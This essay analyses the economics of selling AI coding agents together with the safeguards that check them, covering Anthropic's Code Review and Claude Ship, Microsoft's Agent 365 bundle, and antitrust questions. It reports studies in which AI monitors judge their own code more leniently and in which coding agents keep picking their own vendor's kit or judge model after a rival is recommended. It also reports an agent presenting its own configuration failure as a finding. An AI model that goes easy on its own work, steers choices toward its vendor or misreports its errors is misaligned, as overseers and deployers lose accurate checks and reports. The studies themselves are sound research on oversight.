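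In the example with 100 developers, 40 of the 2,000 monthly changes contain a costly error, and Code Review stops 24 of those changes. If each repair leads to another $20 review, the extra reviews add $480 to a monthly bill of $40,000. Halving the error rate would cost Anthropic $240 a month in reviews, plus whatever it would have earned from the repairs no longer needed.

Minor problems could matter more because they are much more common. If comments on half of all changes led to a repair and a second review, the extra reviews would cost $20,000 a month. Companies can limit this cost by having each pull request reviewed only once, or by telling Code Review to drop minor points after the first round. Anthropic suggests the second option to stop a one-line fix "from reaching round seven on style alone".

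As in the earlier model, the error rate mainly affects whether a company buys reviews at all. At $20 a review, if the error rate halved to 1 percent, a company that loses $2,000 per error would cancel, and Anthropic would lose the whole $40,000 a month. A company that loses $10,000 per error would keep buying reviews. Anthropic's incentive therefore depends on how many customers would cancel if the agent improved, which only Anthropic is well placed to estimate.

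Some customers would keep paying even if errors became rare, because reviews also save staff time. Wang says the Claude Code team wants most of its changes to be merged with at most one person involved. If a review replaces half an hour that an engineer would have spent reading the change, at $100 an hour, it is worth $50 whether or not it finds a bug.

Anthropic also offers cheaper checks, which is some evidence against the suspicion that it relies on errors to sell expensive reviews. Its older, less thorough reviewer, which runs through GitHub, is open source. Claude Code also has a built-in review command. According to Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, the command runs in the developer's own session, and only its deepest setting, which runs in the cloud, may be billed separately from the developer's plan.

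### Claude Ship

Code Review became generally available on October 15, 2026. By then, most reviews took 6 to 10 minutes, compared with an average of 20 during the preview, according to a Taiwanese news report, *Anthropic Claude Code 程式碼審查全面開放 效率提升三倍* (林, 2026). The next month, Anthropic made it part of a suite of three agents, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026). The other two, PR Steward and Claude Approvals, were new and still in beta.

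PR Steward fixes problems found by Code review, other tools or people, and handles failed tests and conflicts with other changes. Claude Approvals applies the team's own policy, which can let Claude approve routine changes and require a person to approve riskier ones. In March, Anthropic said Code Review would not approve changes because that was "still a human call". By November, Claude could write, review, repair and approve a change without a person reading it, if the team's policy allowed it.

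*Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how Anthropic itself uses the product. After a customer misunderstood a documentation page, a product manager asked Claude whether anyone was already fixing it. Claude opened a pull request with a correction, Code Review found no serious problem, a documentation reviewer signed off, and Claude Approvals approved the change. It was merged that evening. A person still checked the wording, and an error in a help page would have done little harm.

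Claude Ship is available on the Team and Enterprise plans. Administrators can set monthly spending limits for both Code Review and PR Steward, which suggests that Anthropic charges for repairs by usage as well. Eligible Enterprise customers can claim at least $10,000 in credits until January 15, 2027, and have 30 days to use them. At $20 a review, $10,000 would cover 500 reviews, or one week of changes at the company with 100 developers.

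A company could learn from a free trial whether its engineers find the comments useful, but it could not measure the catch rate with any precision. If 2 percent of changes contain a costly error, a trial of 500 changes would include only about 10 such errors. By the end of the trial, the company would also have set up its repositories around the product.

PR Steward probably raises the catch rate, since findings no longer wait for someone to act on them. But deployers may learn less about how often the agent errs, because many of its mistakes will be fixed before anyone looks. Companies can still count the repairs, because PR Steward leaves a comment after every push explaining what it changed and how to undo it.

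Anthropic advises most customers to start Claude Approvals in a mode where it posts its decisions but approves nothing. It also warns that Claude Ship may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Ship*, quotes an engineering director at the telecommunications company TELUS, who says that Code Review caught real issues in many cases before human review and that the company keeps a human in the loop. Anthropic chose that testimonial, but TELUS has used all three agents.

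### Reviewers from other companies

Other vendors of coding agents have charged for reviews differently. When Code Review came out, VentureBeat reported that a subscription to Copilot, the coding assistant from Microsoft's GitHub, already included code review. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, charged a flat $40 per user per month for its reviewer, Bugbot, when it came out of beta in July 2025. At that price, Bugbot would have cost $4,000 a month for 100 developers, a tenth of the Code Review bill in the example.

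| Product | How the customer pays | What another repair and review means for the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Enterprise plan | $20 per seat per month plus metered usage | More revenue |
| Claude Code, Pro, Max and Ultra plans | Flat fee up to a usage limit | More computing costs |
| Code Review | Metered, $15 to $25 on average | More revenue |
| Copilot code review, March 2026 | Included in the subscription | More computing costs |
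| Bugbot, July 2025 | Flat $40 per user per month | More computing costs |

A vendor that includes reviews in a flat fee has no reason to welcome errors, but it has a reason to keep each review short. A vendor that charges by usage can afford to let several agents read a change for 20 minutes. Anthropic makes roughly this argument when it describes Code Review as more thorough and more expensive than the alternatives. Its spokesperson told VentureBeat that developers use a range of tools and that the company builds for that. At launch, Anthropic had published no comparison that would show whether the extra depth is worth ten times the price.

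CodeRabbit sells reviews for code from any agent, at prices that VentureBeat describes as significantly lower than Anthropic's. It benefits from errors in every vendor's agent but can't make those agents more or less reliable. This gives it a reason to publicize errors that rival agent vendors may prefer not to mention. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*, for instance, cites a study in which CodeRabbit found that AI speeds up coding but produces more errors. The same commercial interest could lead CodeRabbit to overstate the problem.

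An independent reviewer can choose among models from different developers. *GPT-6 Astra in code review* (Thorelli and Al-Hossami, 2026) reports that in CodeRabbit's test on a set of labeled bugs, OpenAI's model caught about 4 percent more of them. Anthropic's launch figures lacked this kind of test, though CodeRabbit was testing its own product.

Anthropic may still earn money when a customer buys from CodeRabbit. Anthropic's *Code review platform* lists CodeRabbit among products "Powered by Claude", and customers can pay for it with money they have already committed to spend with Anthropic. In Case C, competition from an independent safeguard removed the vendor's reason to want errors, but that reason partly returns if the independent company rents its models from the same vendor.

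A reviewer built on the same model as the agent may also overlook the same mistakes. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) examined 51 cases in which a second model checked a change that Claude had already passed, and found that the second model caught a serious bug in 29.

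## Experiments on models checking their own work

A second model found 29 serious bugs in code that Claude had passed. The second model may catch bugs that Claude misses, or any second review may find more bugs. A deployer can buy a second review from its current vendor, but if a model is especially bad at finding its own errors, the deployer should look for a safeguard that runs on a different model.

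A model could be a poor checker of its own work in three ways. The agent and the safeguard may share blind spots and fail on the same items. The model may favor its own output over equally good work from another source. Or it may fail to correct its own mistake when it would correct the same mistake in someone else's work. Using a different model as the safeguard can help with shared blind spots, while a fresh session with the same model may be enough to get it to correct its own mistakes.

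### What an overlap would cost

In the running example, the agent makes 20 costly errors in 1,000 tasks, and a safeguard that catches 60 percent of them leaves 8, which cost $8,000. If the safeguard catches 60 percent of errors in general but only 40 percent of those made by the model it runs on, it leaves 12 of the agent's errors, which cost $12,000. An independent safeguard that catches 60 percent would then be worth $4 more per task to the deployer.

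The deployer may not notice the difference, because it sees only the 8 errors that the safeguard reports. If the deployer trusts the 60 percent figure, it will conclude that the agent made about 13 errors and that 5 got through. It will estimate the error rate at 1.3 percent instead of 2 percent and could overpay for the agent by almost $7 a task. A vendor therefore has little commercial reason to look for this kind of overlap until its customers start tracing failures back to the agent.

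### Shared blind spots

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, they did so 60 percent of the time on average, while random guesses among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. On another leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, models picked the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random guesses.

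After allowing for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, but only by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger one. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them on different architectures. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports something similar for forecasts. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. So a deployer that gets its safeguard from another company probably avoids only some of the shared errors.

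A checker that shares another model's mistakes is lenient, since it will accept wrong answers that it would have given itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge the answers of 39 models without seeing the correct ones. One judge, the largest Qwen2.5 model, marked 71 percent of a small Qwen2.5 model's answers as correct, and 67 percent of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

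*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of self-checking with outside checking. It covers 37 models and nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to social science. It measures a checker's usefulness by how much more accurate the accepted answers are than the answers as a whole. If a model is right 70 percent of the time and 85 percent of the answers the checker accepts are right, the checker adds 15 percentage points. Models added least when they checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from another family of models. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker let through.

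Lu and colleagues suspect that strong models gain little from checking their own answers because they already check their work while answering. They searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96 percent of Qwen3's answers and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. If their explanation is right, the errors left in a good agent's work are mostly ones that its model is bad at detecting. A safeguard running on the same model would then catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as the agent gets better at checking itself.

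All of these models had openly available weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and were probably much smaller than those vendors sell as agents. Checking helped more with mathematics and logic than with questions of fact. Code is probably closer to mathematics, since a checker can trace what a program does without knowing many outside facts.

### Favoring one's own output

Researchers noticed early on that models rate their own writing highly. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, models scored news summaries from one to five, and GPT-4 was much better than two weaker models at recognizing its own summaries. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quoted a hiring experiment in which models preferred résumés they had written to ones written by people, even when the quality was the same. The measured bias ranged from 68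 to 88 percent.

For code, the clearest evidence is in a post on the forum LessWrong, *self attribution bias when ai monitors go easy on themselves*. When models judged code from another source, they scored 0.99, meaning they rated correct code above faulty code in roughly 99 of 100 pairs. When they judged code they had just written, the score fell to 0.89. A vendor that tests its reviewer on a fixed collection of bugs would miss this drop and overstate the share of bugs it catches.

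The name on the code seems to matter much less. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* describes three experiments with two coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in OpenAI's Codex. In one, the agents graded 25 pieces of Python code of varying quality. The researchers told them at random that Claude, Codex or a person had written the code, or named no author. Neither agent gave meaningfully higher grades to code labeled with its own company's name, and both gave slightly higher grades when told a person had written the code. This is good evidence that the agents don't favor their own company's label, but it doesn't rule out leniency toward code they actually wrote, because the researchers varied only the label.

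### The 64.5 percent figure

Xu and Ye (2026), in CodeRabbit's marketing article *The more AI writes the code, the more review needs independence*, say that models with a "self-correction blind spot" fail 64.5 percent of the time on average "when asked to correct errors they produced themselves".

The number comes from Tsui (2025), *Self-Correction Bench*, where it means something else. Tsui inserted a mistake, such as an answer of 3 to "What is 1 + 1?", either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, as if the model had written it. The model then continued from there. The blind spot is the percentage by which the model's success rate drops when the same mistake appears in its own reply rather than in the user's message. If a model recovers from 80 percent of mistakes in the user's message and 28 percent of those in its own reply, its blind spot is 65 percent.

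The 64.5 percent average covers 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. Reasoning models showed little or no gap, and some were slightly better at correcting mistakes in their own replies. Most coding agents now run on reasoning models, so the figure is probably of little use for judging them. Tsui also warns that the figure is not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in real use.

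The effect was much smaller for errors that models had actually made. When Tsui showed them these errors in a user's message, the models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 percent of the ones they had originally left uncorrected. The models clearly had the knowledge to catch the errors they caught, so the range is a lower bound on the share they knew enough to catch.

Reviewers such as Code Review receive the finished change as input, just as a model receives a user's message that contains a mistake. Tsui makes a similar point about systems in which one agent passes its output to another. A separate review may therefore remove much of this effect, even when the same model writes and reviews the change.

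In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on tasks that the research group Epoch AI does regularly. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra, working alone, set the token limit too low for the models it was evaluating, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This is only one example, but it shows that a recent reasoning model can still miss its own mistake.

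### Two tests of code review

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 medium and hard competition problems. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's. The reviewer could not run the code and had to submit either the original program or a corrected one. Before review, 33 of GPT-5.5's programs and 10 of Claude's failed the hidden tests.

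| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken | Pass rate before and after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% to 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% to 89.7% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% to 91.4% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% to 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 fixed 64 percent of its own errors, while Claude fixed 79 percent of GPT-5.5's errors. GPT-5.5 may have done worse because it was reviewing its own work, or because Claude was the stronger programmer. Each model fixed three of Claude's ten errors, but that sample is too small to say much. GPT-5.5 also broke 13 of Claude's working programs, in one case by replacing a sound method with a faulty one.

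The programs broke partly because the experiment's design required the reviewer to submit a program every time. Code Review only posts comments, so the risk applies to PR Steward. A deployer using PR Steward would need to know how often its repairs do damage.

Self-review was also cheaper, at about 12 cents a problem when GPT-5.5 checked its own work, compared with 25 cents when Claude checked it. Choosing Claude would have given a deployer six more working programs, at about $2.50 each. That is well worth paying if an error costs $1,000, but a deployer needs to know both reviewers' catch rates to make this choice.

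Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7 percent. If 2 percent of tasks contained an error and each missed error cost the deployer $1,000, using both companies' models would save $2.80 more per task than using Claude twice.

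However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model in the test. The gain may therefore come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its independence. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, scored no higher than Claude did on its own. Planted errors also differ from those Claude would make naturally, so the study may understate the overlap.

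Song excluded one set of Claude's reviews because 92 percent of the findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files, and could not verify the other same-model reviews either. The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

In these two studies, using a different reviewer raised the catch rate by between zero and about 15 percentage points, so the 20-point gap in the worked example is high. With a 15-point gap, the overlap would cost the deployer $3,000 per 1,000 tasks instead of $4,000.

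### Which checker a coding agent picks

A deployer's coding agent may choose a safeguard from its own vendor even when an independent one is better. In another of the Free Systems experiments, the two agents wrote code that had to call an AI model, and they could choose which company's software kit to use. In Claude Code, Claude chose Anthropic's kit more than 80 percent of the time, and GPT-5.3 chose OpenAI's almost every time.

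The researchers then told each agent that its rival's kit was faster and better documented, citing invented figures. GPT-5.3 mostly switched, but Claude still chose Anthropic's kit 88 percent of the time. When the researchers ran the same Claude model without Claude Code, it chose Anthropic's kit only 22 percent of the time, and 16 percent when they recommended the rival.

In the last experiment, the agents had to appoint an AI model as a judge in 30 scenarios, such as certifying an election or settling a contract dispute. When given no list of candidates, each agent almost always appointed its own company's model. When the researchers recommended a competitor, Claude still appointed its own company's model 92 percent of the time in Claude Code, compared with 7 percent outside it.

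A deployer that asks its coding agent to build an automatic check will therefore often get one that runs on the same vendor's model, and will pay that vendor for each use. The competition in Case C works only if deployers consider the alternatives. Free Systems traces Claude's choice of kit to a description in Claude Code of when the model should load instructions for Anthropic's kit. This doesn't prove that Anthropic meant to steer its customers, since it's natural for a company's product to work best with its other products. But Anthropic writes that description and could change it without retraining the model.

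### The case for the same vendor

The vendor may also have the best reviewer. GPT-5.5 was independent of Claude, but it did more harm than good when it reviewed Claude's programs. An independent company can get the same quality by renting the vendor's model, but its safeguard will then share the agent's blind spots. A deployer should therefore ask which model a safeguard runs on as well as who sells it. The vendor could reduce the overlap itself by running its safeguard on a different model from the agent's. Even a newer model from the same family can help, as Opus 4.7 did with the bug in Claude Code.

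A vendor also has information that outsiders lack. It probably sees how its agent fails across thousands of deployers, and it can look inside the model. Tsui compared the internal activity of two small models when the same mistake appeared in the user's message and in the model's own reply, and found a consistent difference. Shifting the activity toward the pattern for a user's mistake made the models correct more of the mistakes presented as their own. This requires access to the weights, which a company that rents a model usually doesn't have.

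It is less clear that a vendor would use such knowledge to build a better safeguard, because it could also use it to train a better agent. When Tsui further trained a small Llama model on 5,306 worked examples, many with corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76 percent. If a vendor trained its agent this way, every deployer would benefit without buying an add-on. In a market like Case B, the vendor would not recover the cost of that training through the agent's price.

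## Microsoft's bundle of agents and agent security

Microsoft charges for agent security per user, so it collects the same fee however many mistakes a customer's agents make. That avoids one problem with metered code review, where the vendor earns more from repairs and repeat reviews. But Microsoft also bundles agent security with its office software and AI assistant, at a price that makes it very hard for independent sellers to compete.

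### What Agent 365 does

Agent 365 went on sale in May 2026. *M365 E7 to Launch May 1 for $99 Per User Per Month* (Foley, 2026) describes it as a set of features from other Microsoft products: Entra for managing identities, Purview for compliance and Defender for security threats.

A company first registers its agents, and each one gets an identity, similar to an employee's account. Administrators use that identity to control which files and applications the agent can open. Agent 365 then records the agent's activity, flags suspicious behavior and can block an action or withdraw the agent's access.

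If an agent that answers suppliers' emails started attaching a file of customers' bank details, Agent 365 could stop the email and alert the security staff. It would help much less if the agent sent the right file with a wrong price in it. Agent 365's catch rate therefore depends heavily on the kind of error, and a deployer worried mainly about its agents' bad judgment would need some other check.

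Every customer with a Microsoft cloud subscription gets the basic functions free. According to Microsoft's licensing FAQ, these include the registry, simple usage figures and the ability to block or delete an agent. Threat detection, protection against data leaks and control over an agent's tools require a license. A company can block a misbehaving agent at no extra cost, but it pays for most of the functions that would detect the misbehavior.

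Agent 365 also covers other vendors' agents. In November, Microsoft (2026) announced that agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Salesforce and several others would get Entra identities, and that the rollout was due to finish in December. On some platforms, administrators can see what an agent was asked to do, what it did and whether it succeeded. This information could help a deployer compare agents from different vendors, though Microsoft owns the dashboard and sells some of the agents being compared.

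### Less than nothing for agent security

An Agent 365 license costs $15 per user per month and covers all the agents that the person uses or manages. Microsoft 365 E7 costs $99 and combines Agent 365 with three other products: E5, Microsoft's most complete office and security suite before E7, which costs $60; the AI assistant Copilot, which costs $30; and the Entra Suite, which controls access to networks and applications and costs $12.

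The four products cost $117 per user when bought separately, $18 more than the E7 bundle. The three products other than Agent 365 cost $102, so a company that wants those three pays $3 less per user if it buys E7 and gets agent security as well.

Other customers get a smaller discount. The table shows the most an independent company could charge for a product exactly as good as Agent 365.

| What the customer wants besides agent security | Cost without Agent 365 | Lowest cost with Agent 365 | Most an equally good rival can charge |
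|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | $60 | $75 | $15 |
| E5 and Entra Suite | $72 | $87 | $15 |
| E5 and Copilot | $90 | $99 (E7) | $9 |
| E5, Copilot and Entra Suite | $102 | $99 (E7) | −$3 |

These are list prices, and large companies usually negotiate their own.

An independent company might not cover its costs even if its product is better than Microsoft's. Suppose Agent 365 prevents losses of $20 per user per month, an independent product prevents $25, and each costs $8 to supply. If a customer would otherwise buy Agent 365 for $15, the independent company could charge up to $20. But a customer that already has Agent 365 through E7 would pay at most $5 to replace it, which is less than the $8 supply cost. An independent company whose product catches quite different failures would do better, since the customer would have reason to use both.

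Microsoft has also tied the $15 license to its other products. An enterprise can buy it only for people who already have E5, or both the Defender and Purview suites. In an example from the licensing FAQ, a company with 5,000 people on Copilot and E3, a cheaper office suite, cannot buy Agent 365 for any of them. Microsoft gives a technical reason for the requirement. Without the functions in E5, for instance, Defender can't detect agents running on employees' own computers. Existing contracts are exempt until renewal.

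E7 sales have grown quickly from a small base. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that hundreds of enterprises had bought millions of seats within two months, and that the accounting firm EY had deployed E7 to 400,000 employees. By late October, E7 had thousands of customers, but Microsoft still gave the number of seats only as "millions" (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Microsoft 365 has 470 million paid seats in total, according to Redmond's *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (2026), so five million E7 seats would be about 1 percent.

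Microsoft also reported more than 50 million registered agents in October, but registration is free, so that figure is a poor measure of how many customers pay for protection. Copilot had just over 30 million paid seats in July. For now, most Microsoft 365 customers don't buy the combination of products that makes agent security free, though they may as Copilot spreads.

### Why a seller might bundle without harming anyone

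A discount for buying several products together is often harmless. Adams and Yellen (1976) showed in *Commodity Bundling and the Burden of Monopoly* that a seller can profit from bundling simply because its customers value the products differently.

Suppose a law firm would pay up to $30 per user for an AI assistant and $10 for agent security. A logistics company of the same size, which runs many agents but writes few documents, would pay up to $12 for the assistant and $28 for the security. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that both products cost nothing to supply.

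If the seller prices the products separately, it earns the most by charging $30 for the assistant and $28 for the security. The law firm buys only the assistant, the logistics company buys only the security, and the seller earns $58 from one user at each company. Both companies value the pair at $40. If the seller offers the bundle at that price, both buy it, the seller earns $80, and each company uses a product it would not have bought separately.

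The seller gains from bundling because the two buyers have opposite preferences. If the law firm valued the products at $30 and $28 and the logistics company valued them at $12 and $10, the seller would earn $58 with or without the bundle. Bundling can also be wasteful when products cost something to supply. In the original example, if agent security cost $12 per user to supply, the law firm would receive a product it values at only $10.

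Microsoft sells both the bundle and its separate parts, which Adams and Yellen call mixed bundling. Microsoft's customers probably differ in roughly this way, so E7 could be profitable even if no independent company sold agent security.

### Can a monopolist profit twice?

Starting in the 1950s, scholars at the University of Chicago argued that a monopolist gains nothing by forcing customers to take a second product. Suppose a customer will pay $60 for office software that only one company sells. Agent security is worth $20 to the customer, and competing firms sell it at their cost of $8. The customer gains $12 by buying it from one of them.

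If the company sells its office software and security only as a bundle, the customer will buy only if it comes out at least $12 ahead, so it will pay at most $68 for products worth $80 to it. The seller spends $8 to supply the security and keeps $60, the same as it earned from the office software alone. If rivals' security were worth $25 and the seller's own were still worth $20, bundling would cost the seller $5.

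Whinston (1990) pointed out in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* that this argument assumes the rivals will survive. A security company has to pay its researchers and engineers however many customers it has. Suppose an independent company has fixed costs of $60 million a year and earns $10 a month per user after running costs. With 800,000 users, it makes a profit of $36 million a year. If a bundle takes half of those users, the company loses $12 million a year and will eventually close. The remaining 400,000 users then lose the product, including those who never wanted the bundle.

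In Whinston's model, the seller has to commit to the bundle. Bundling makes the seller compete harder for security customers, because losing one also means losing the profit on that customer's office software. The resulting low prices are profitable only if they drive the rival out or keep it from entering. If the rival expects the seller to drop the bundle later, it may stay in the market. A discount on a price list is easy to withdraw, so E7's price is a weak commitment. Building Agent 365 to depend on functions in E5 is a stronger one, whatever Microsoft's reasons for the design.

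The argument is weaker for products that customers use together. If Agent 365's rivals protected only Microsoft's agents, and nobody could use those agents without Microsoft's software, Microsoft would usually benefit from a good rival. The rival's product would make the agents worth more, and Microsoft could charge more for them. But companies also need security for agents from Salesforce, Anthropic and OpenAI, and Agent 365 competes for that business. Whinston found that excluding rivals can be profitable in such cases, though the overall effect on buyers is uncertain.

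Nalebuff (2004), in *Bundling as an Entry Barrier*, shows how a bundle can keep rivals out even without a costly price war. In his example, a seller offers two products that cost nothing to supply. Customers' values for each product are spread evenly between $0 and $100, and how much a customer values one is unrelated to how much they value the other. If the seller sells the products separately, it earns the most by charging $50 for each. A rival that makes only one of them can charge slightly less than $50 and sell to about half of all customers, earning almost $25 per potential customer if the seller doesn't respond.

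Now the seller offers the two products only as a $100 bundle. Many customers who like the rival's product also want the seller's other product, which they can't buy separately. The rival's most profitable price falls to about $33. At that price, it sells to 44 percent of customers and earns just under $15 per potential customer. A company that needed $20 per potential customer to cover its fixed costs would have entered the market before the bundle but now stays out.

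If no rival enters, the seller's most profitable price for the bundle is about $82, and it earns more than it did from separate sales. At that price a rival could earn only about $11. Because the same price both maximizes the seller's profit and protects it from rivals, a regulator would find it hard to infer a motive from the price.

E7 is less restrictive than Nalebuff's bundle because customers can still buy E5 and Copilot separately. But companies that want everything except Agent 365 save nothing by buying the products separately, so an independent seller faces much the same difficulty as it would against Nalebuff's bundle. The seller's natural response is to join another bundle.

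### What the flat price gives and the bundle takes away

In the worked model, a vendor that sold its safeguard separately to uninformed buyers lost $6 a task by halving its agent's error rate. With a flat-price bundle, the same improvement leaves the vendor's revenue unchanged and saves some computing power, because there are fewer incidents to analyze.

But the vendor earns nothing extra unless deployers can see the improvement. The independent companies that a bundle drives out of the market are among the most likely to reveal it, because they can attract customers by finding failures that Microsoft's tools missed. Whinston and Nalebuff treat a rival's product only as competition for sales. A rival safeguard can also damage the reputation of the vendor's agent, which gives the vendor another reason to exclude it.

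The bundle may also weaken Microsoft's incentive to improve the safeguard. A company that buys E7 for Word, Excel and Copilot will probably renew it even if Agent 365 misses more problems than it should.

Microsoft may not keep the price flat. Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's answers from July, lists the same prices as today, with no usage charges "yet". Microsoft's newer security system, Perception, will charge by consumption once it leaves preview. In October, Microsoft gave Perception "Guardian agents" that continuously watch other agents and try to prevent unsafe actions. If more agents, or more suspicious ones, need more watching, agents' errors could again increase Microsoft's revenue from safeguards.

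Microsoft is also moving its agents toward metered billing. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that from December 1, 2026, Copilot licenses for small and midsize businesses include usage-based billing by default. The default limit is 4,000 credits per user per month, and the Microsoft partners that sell these licenses can set it to zero. Microsoft also rents virtual computers for agents at $0.40 an hour. If an agent takes three hours to do a one-hour job because it keeps repeating a failed step, the deployer pays an extra 80 cents.

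Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors in October that the company's approach is "to separate intelligence from authority" by enforcing permissions and monitoring outside the model. This is sensible engineering, because no model is perfectly reliable and Microsoft can't retrain the OpenAI and Anthropic models it offers in Copilot. This approach also means much of Microsoft's safety work goes into products it can sell. But Microsoft is training more of its own models, and for those it could invest directly in making the models themselves safer.

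### The independent market

Many independent products remain, but acquisitions are most common among tools that audit or observe agents, which are the most likely to reveal how often agents fail. Agent Security Index records acquisitions of 6 of the 12 tools in this group, compared with 6 of 16 filters and 4 of 15 tools that manage agents' identities.

Some buyers are security or monitoring companies that can offer bundles of their own. Check Point now sells Lakera's filter under its own name, and Dynatrace completed its purchase of Arize's monitoring tool in October. Competition between bundles may be better for deployers than one bundle competing with many small companies, and a security company that sells no agents of its own remains independent of the agents it checks. Not every buyer is independent in this way. Harvey, which sells AI for legal work, announced in September that it was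 buying Guardrails AI.

An acquisition can also end a product's development. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, which made the open-source filter LLM Guard, and the directory now marks LLM Guard as unmaintained. Anyone can still copy the code, but a filter that nobody updates will miss new attacks.

The evidence doesn't show that Microsoft's bundle caused these sales. Nine of the 23 acquisition records date from 2025, before E7 existed, and large companies often buy startups in a young market. New products are still appearing. The directory added five in one week of October, including tools from NVIDIA, Red Hat and BeyondTrust. But those three are established companies with other income, so they can survive a low price for agent security more easily than a startup can.

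### The antitrust inquiries

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, opened its inquiry into Microsoft in 2024. The agency's first demand for information dealt mainly with software licensing and cloud computing, although about a third of the questions concerned AI, Fortune (2025) reported. Competitors had complained that Microsoft made it harder for them to compete by bundling office and security software with its cloud services.

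In early 2026 the FTC sent formal demands to at least half a dozen of those competitors, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). Feiner (2026), in *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target*, describes documents of more than 15 pages. In them, the FTC asks companies about their own plans for bundles, prices and discounts, and about competing with sellers that add features to an AI product or to software like Microsoft 365.

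It is less clear whether the FTC is examining agent security. GRC Report's *FTC Ramps Up Scrutiny of Microsoft's AI & Cloud Practices* lists security and identity tools among the products whose integration the agency is interested in, but Feiner notes that the topics disclosed to The Verge did not include cybersecurity. Microsoft told The Verge that it was cooperating and that its practices promote competition.

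As far as is publicly known, the FTC has not filed a complaint. William Kovacic, a former FTC chair, told Feiner that this kind of information gathering usually happens early in an investigation. The agency's two commissioners could still end the investigation quietly. An American remedy for E7, if one ever comes, is probably years away.

Britain may act sooner. In October 2026 its Competition and Markets Authority proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, citing bundling and high switching costs (The News International, *UK regulator targets Microsoft’s business software over competition concerns*, 2026). The status would let the regulator set rules of conduct for Microsoft without first winning an antitrust case. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, also stresses how hard it is to change suppliers.

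### Access for rival safeguards

A regulator could require Microsoft to give independent safeguards the same information and powers as its own. A rival safeguard would need to see what an agent was asked to do and what it did, and be able to stop an action before it took effect.

Microsoft's licensing FAQ lists the Graph API, which other software uses to read data from Microsoft 365, among the Agent 365 functions that require a paid license. If an independent safeguard needs this API to track a company's agents, the company has to pay for Microsoft's safeguard before it can use the independent one.

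Equal access would not fix the price problem, because even a rival with perfect information would be competing against a product that some customers get for less than nothing. A regulator would also have to require Microsoft to sell E7 without Agent 365. Microsoft already sells E7 without Teams, its chat and meeting program, in line with commitments it made in the European Union. The size of the discount would matter more than the existence of the option. If E7 without Agent 365 were priced at $84, an equally good rival could charge $15 again, but if Microsoft could set the price at $98, the rival could charge only $1.

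This remedy might cost customers money. Microsoft could raise the price of the full bundle instead of lowering the price of the smaller one, and companies that are happy with Agent 365 would then lose part of their discount.

### Separation, and the comparison with auditors

A stricter rule would stop a company from selling a deployer both an agent and the product that checks it. The closest American precedent is the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Critics suspected that Andersen had been lenient to protect that income.

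The act bars auditors from selling certain services to companies whose accounts they audit, including bookkeeping, designing financial information systems and internal auditing. It allows some others, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves. The ban on bookkeeping is the best parallel for vendors that sell both AI agents and the safeguards that check them, because an auditor that kept a company's books would be checking its own work.

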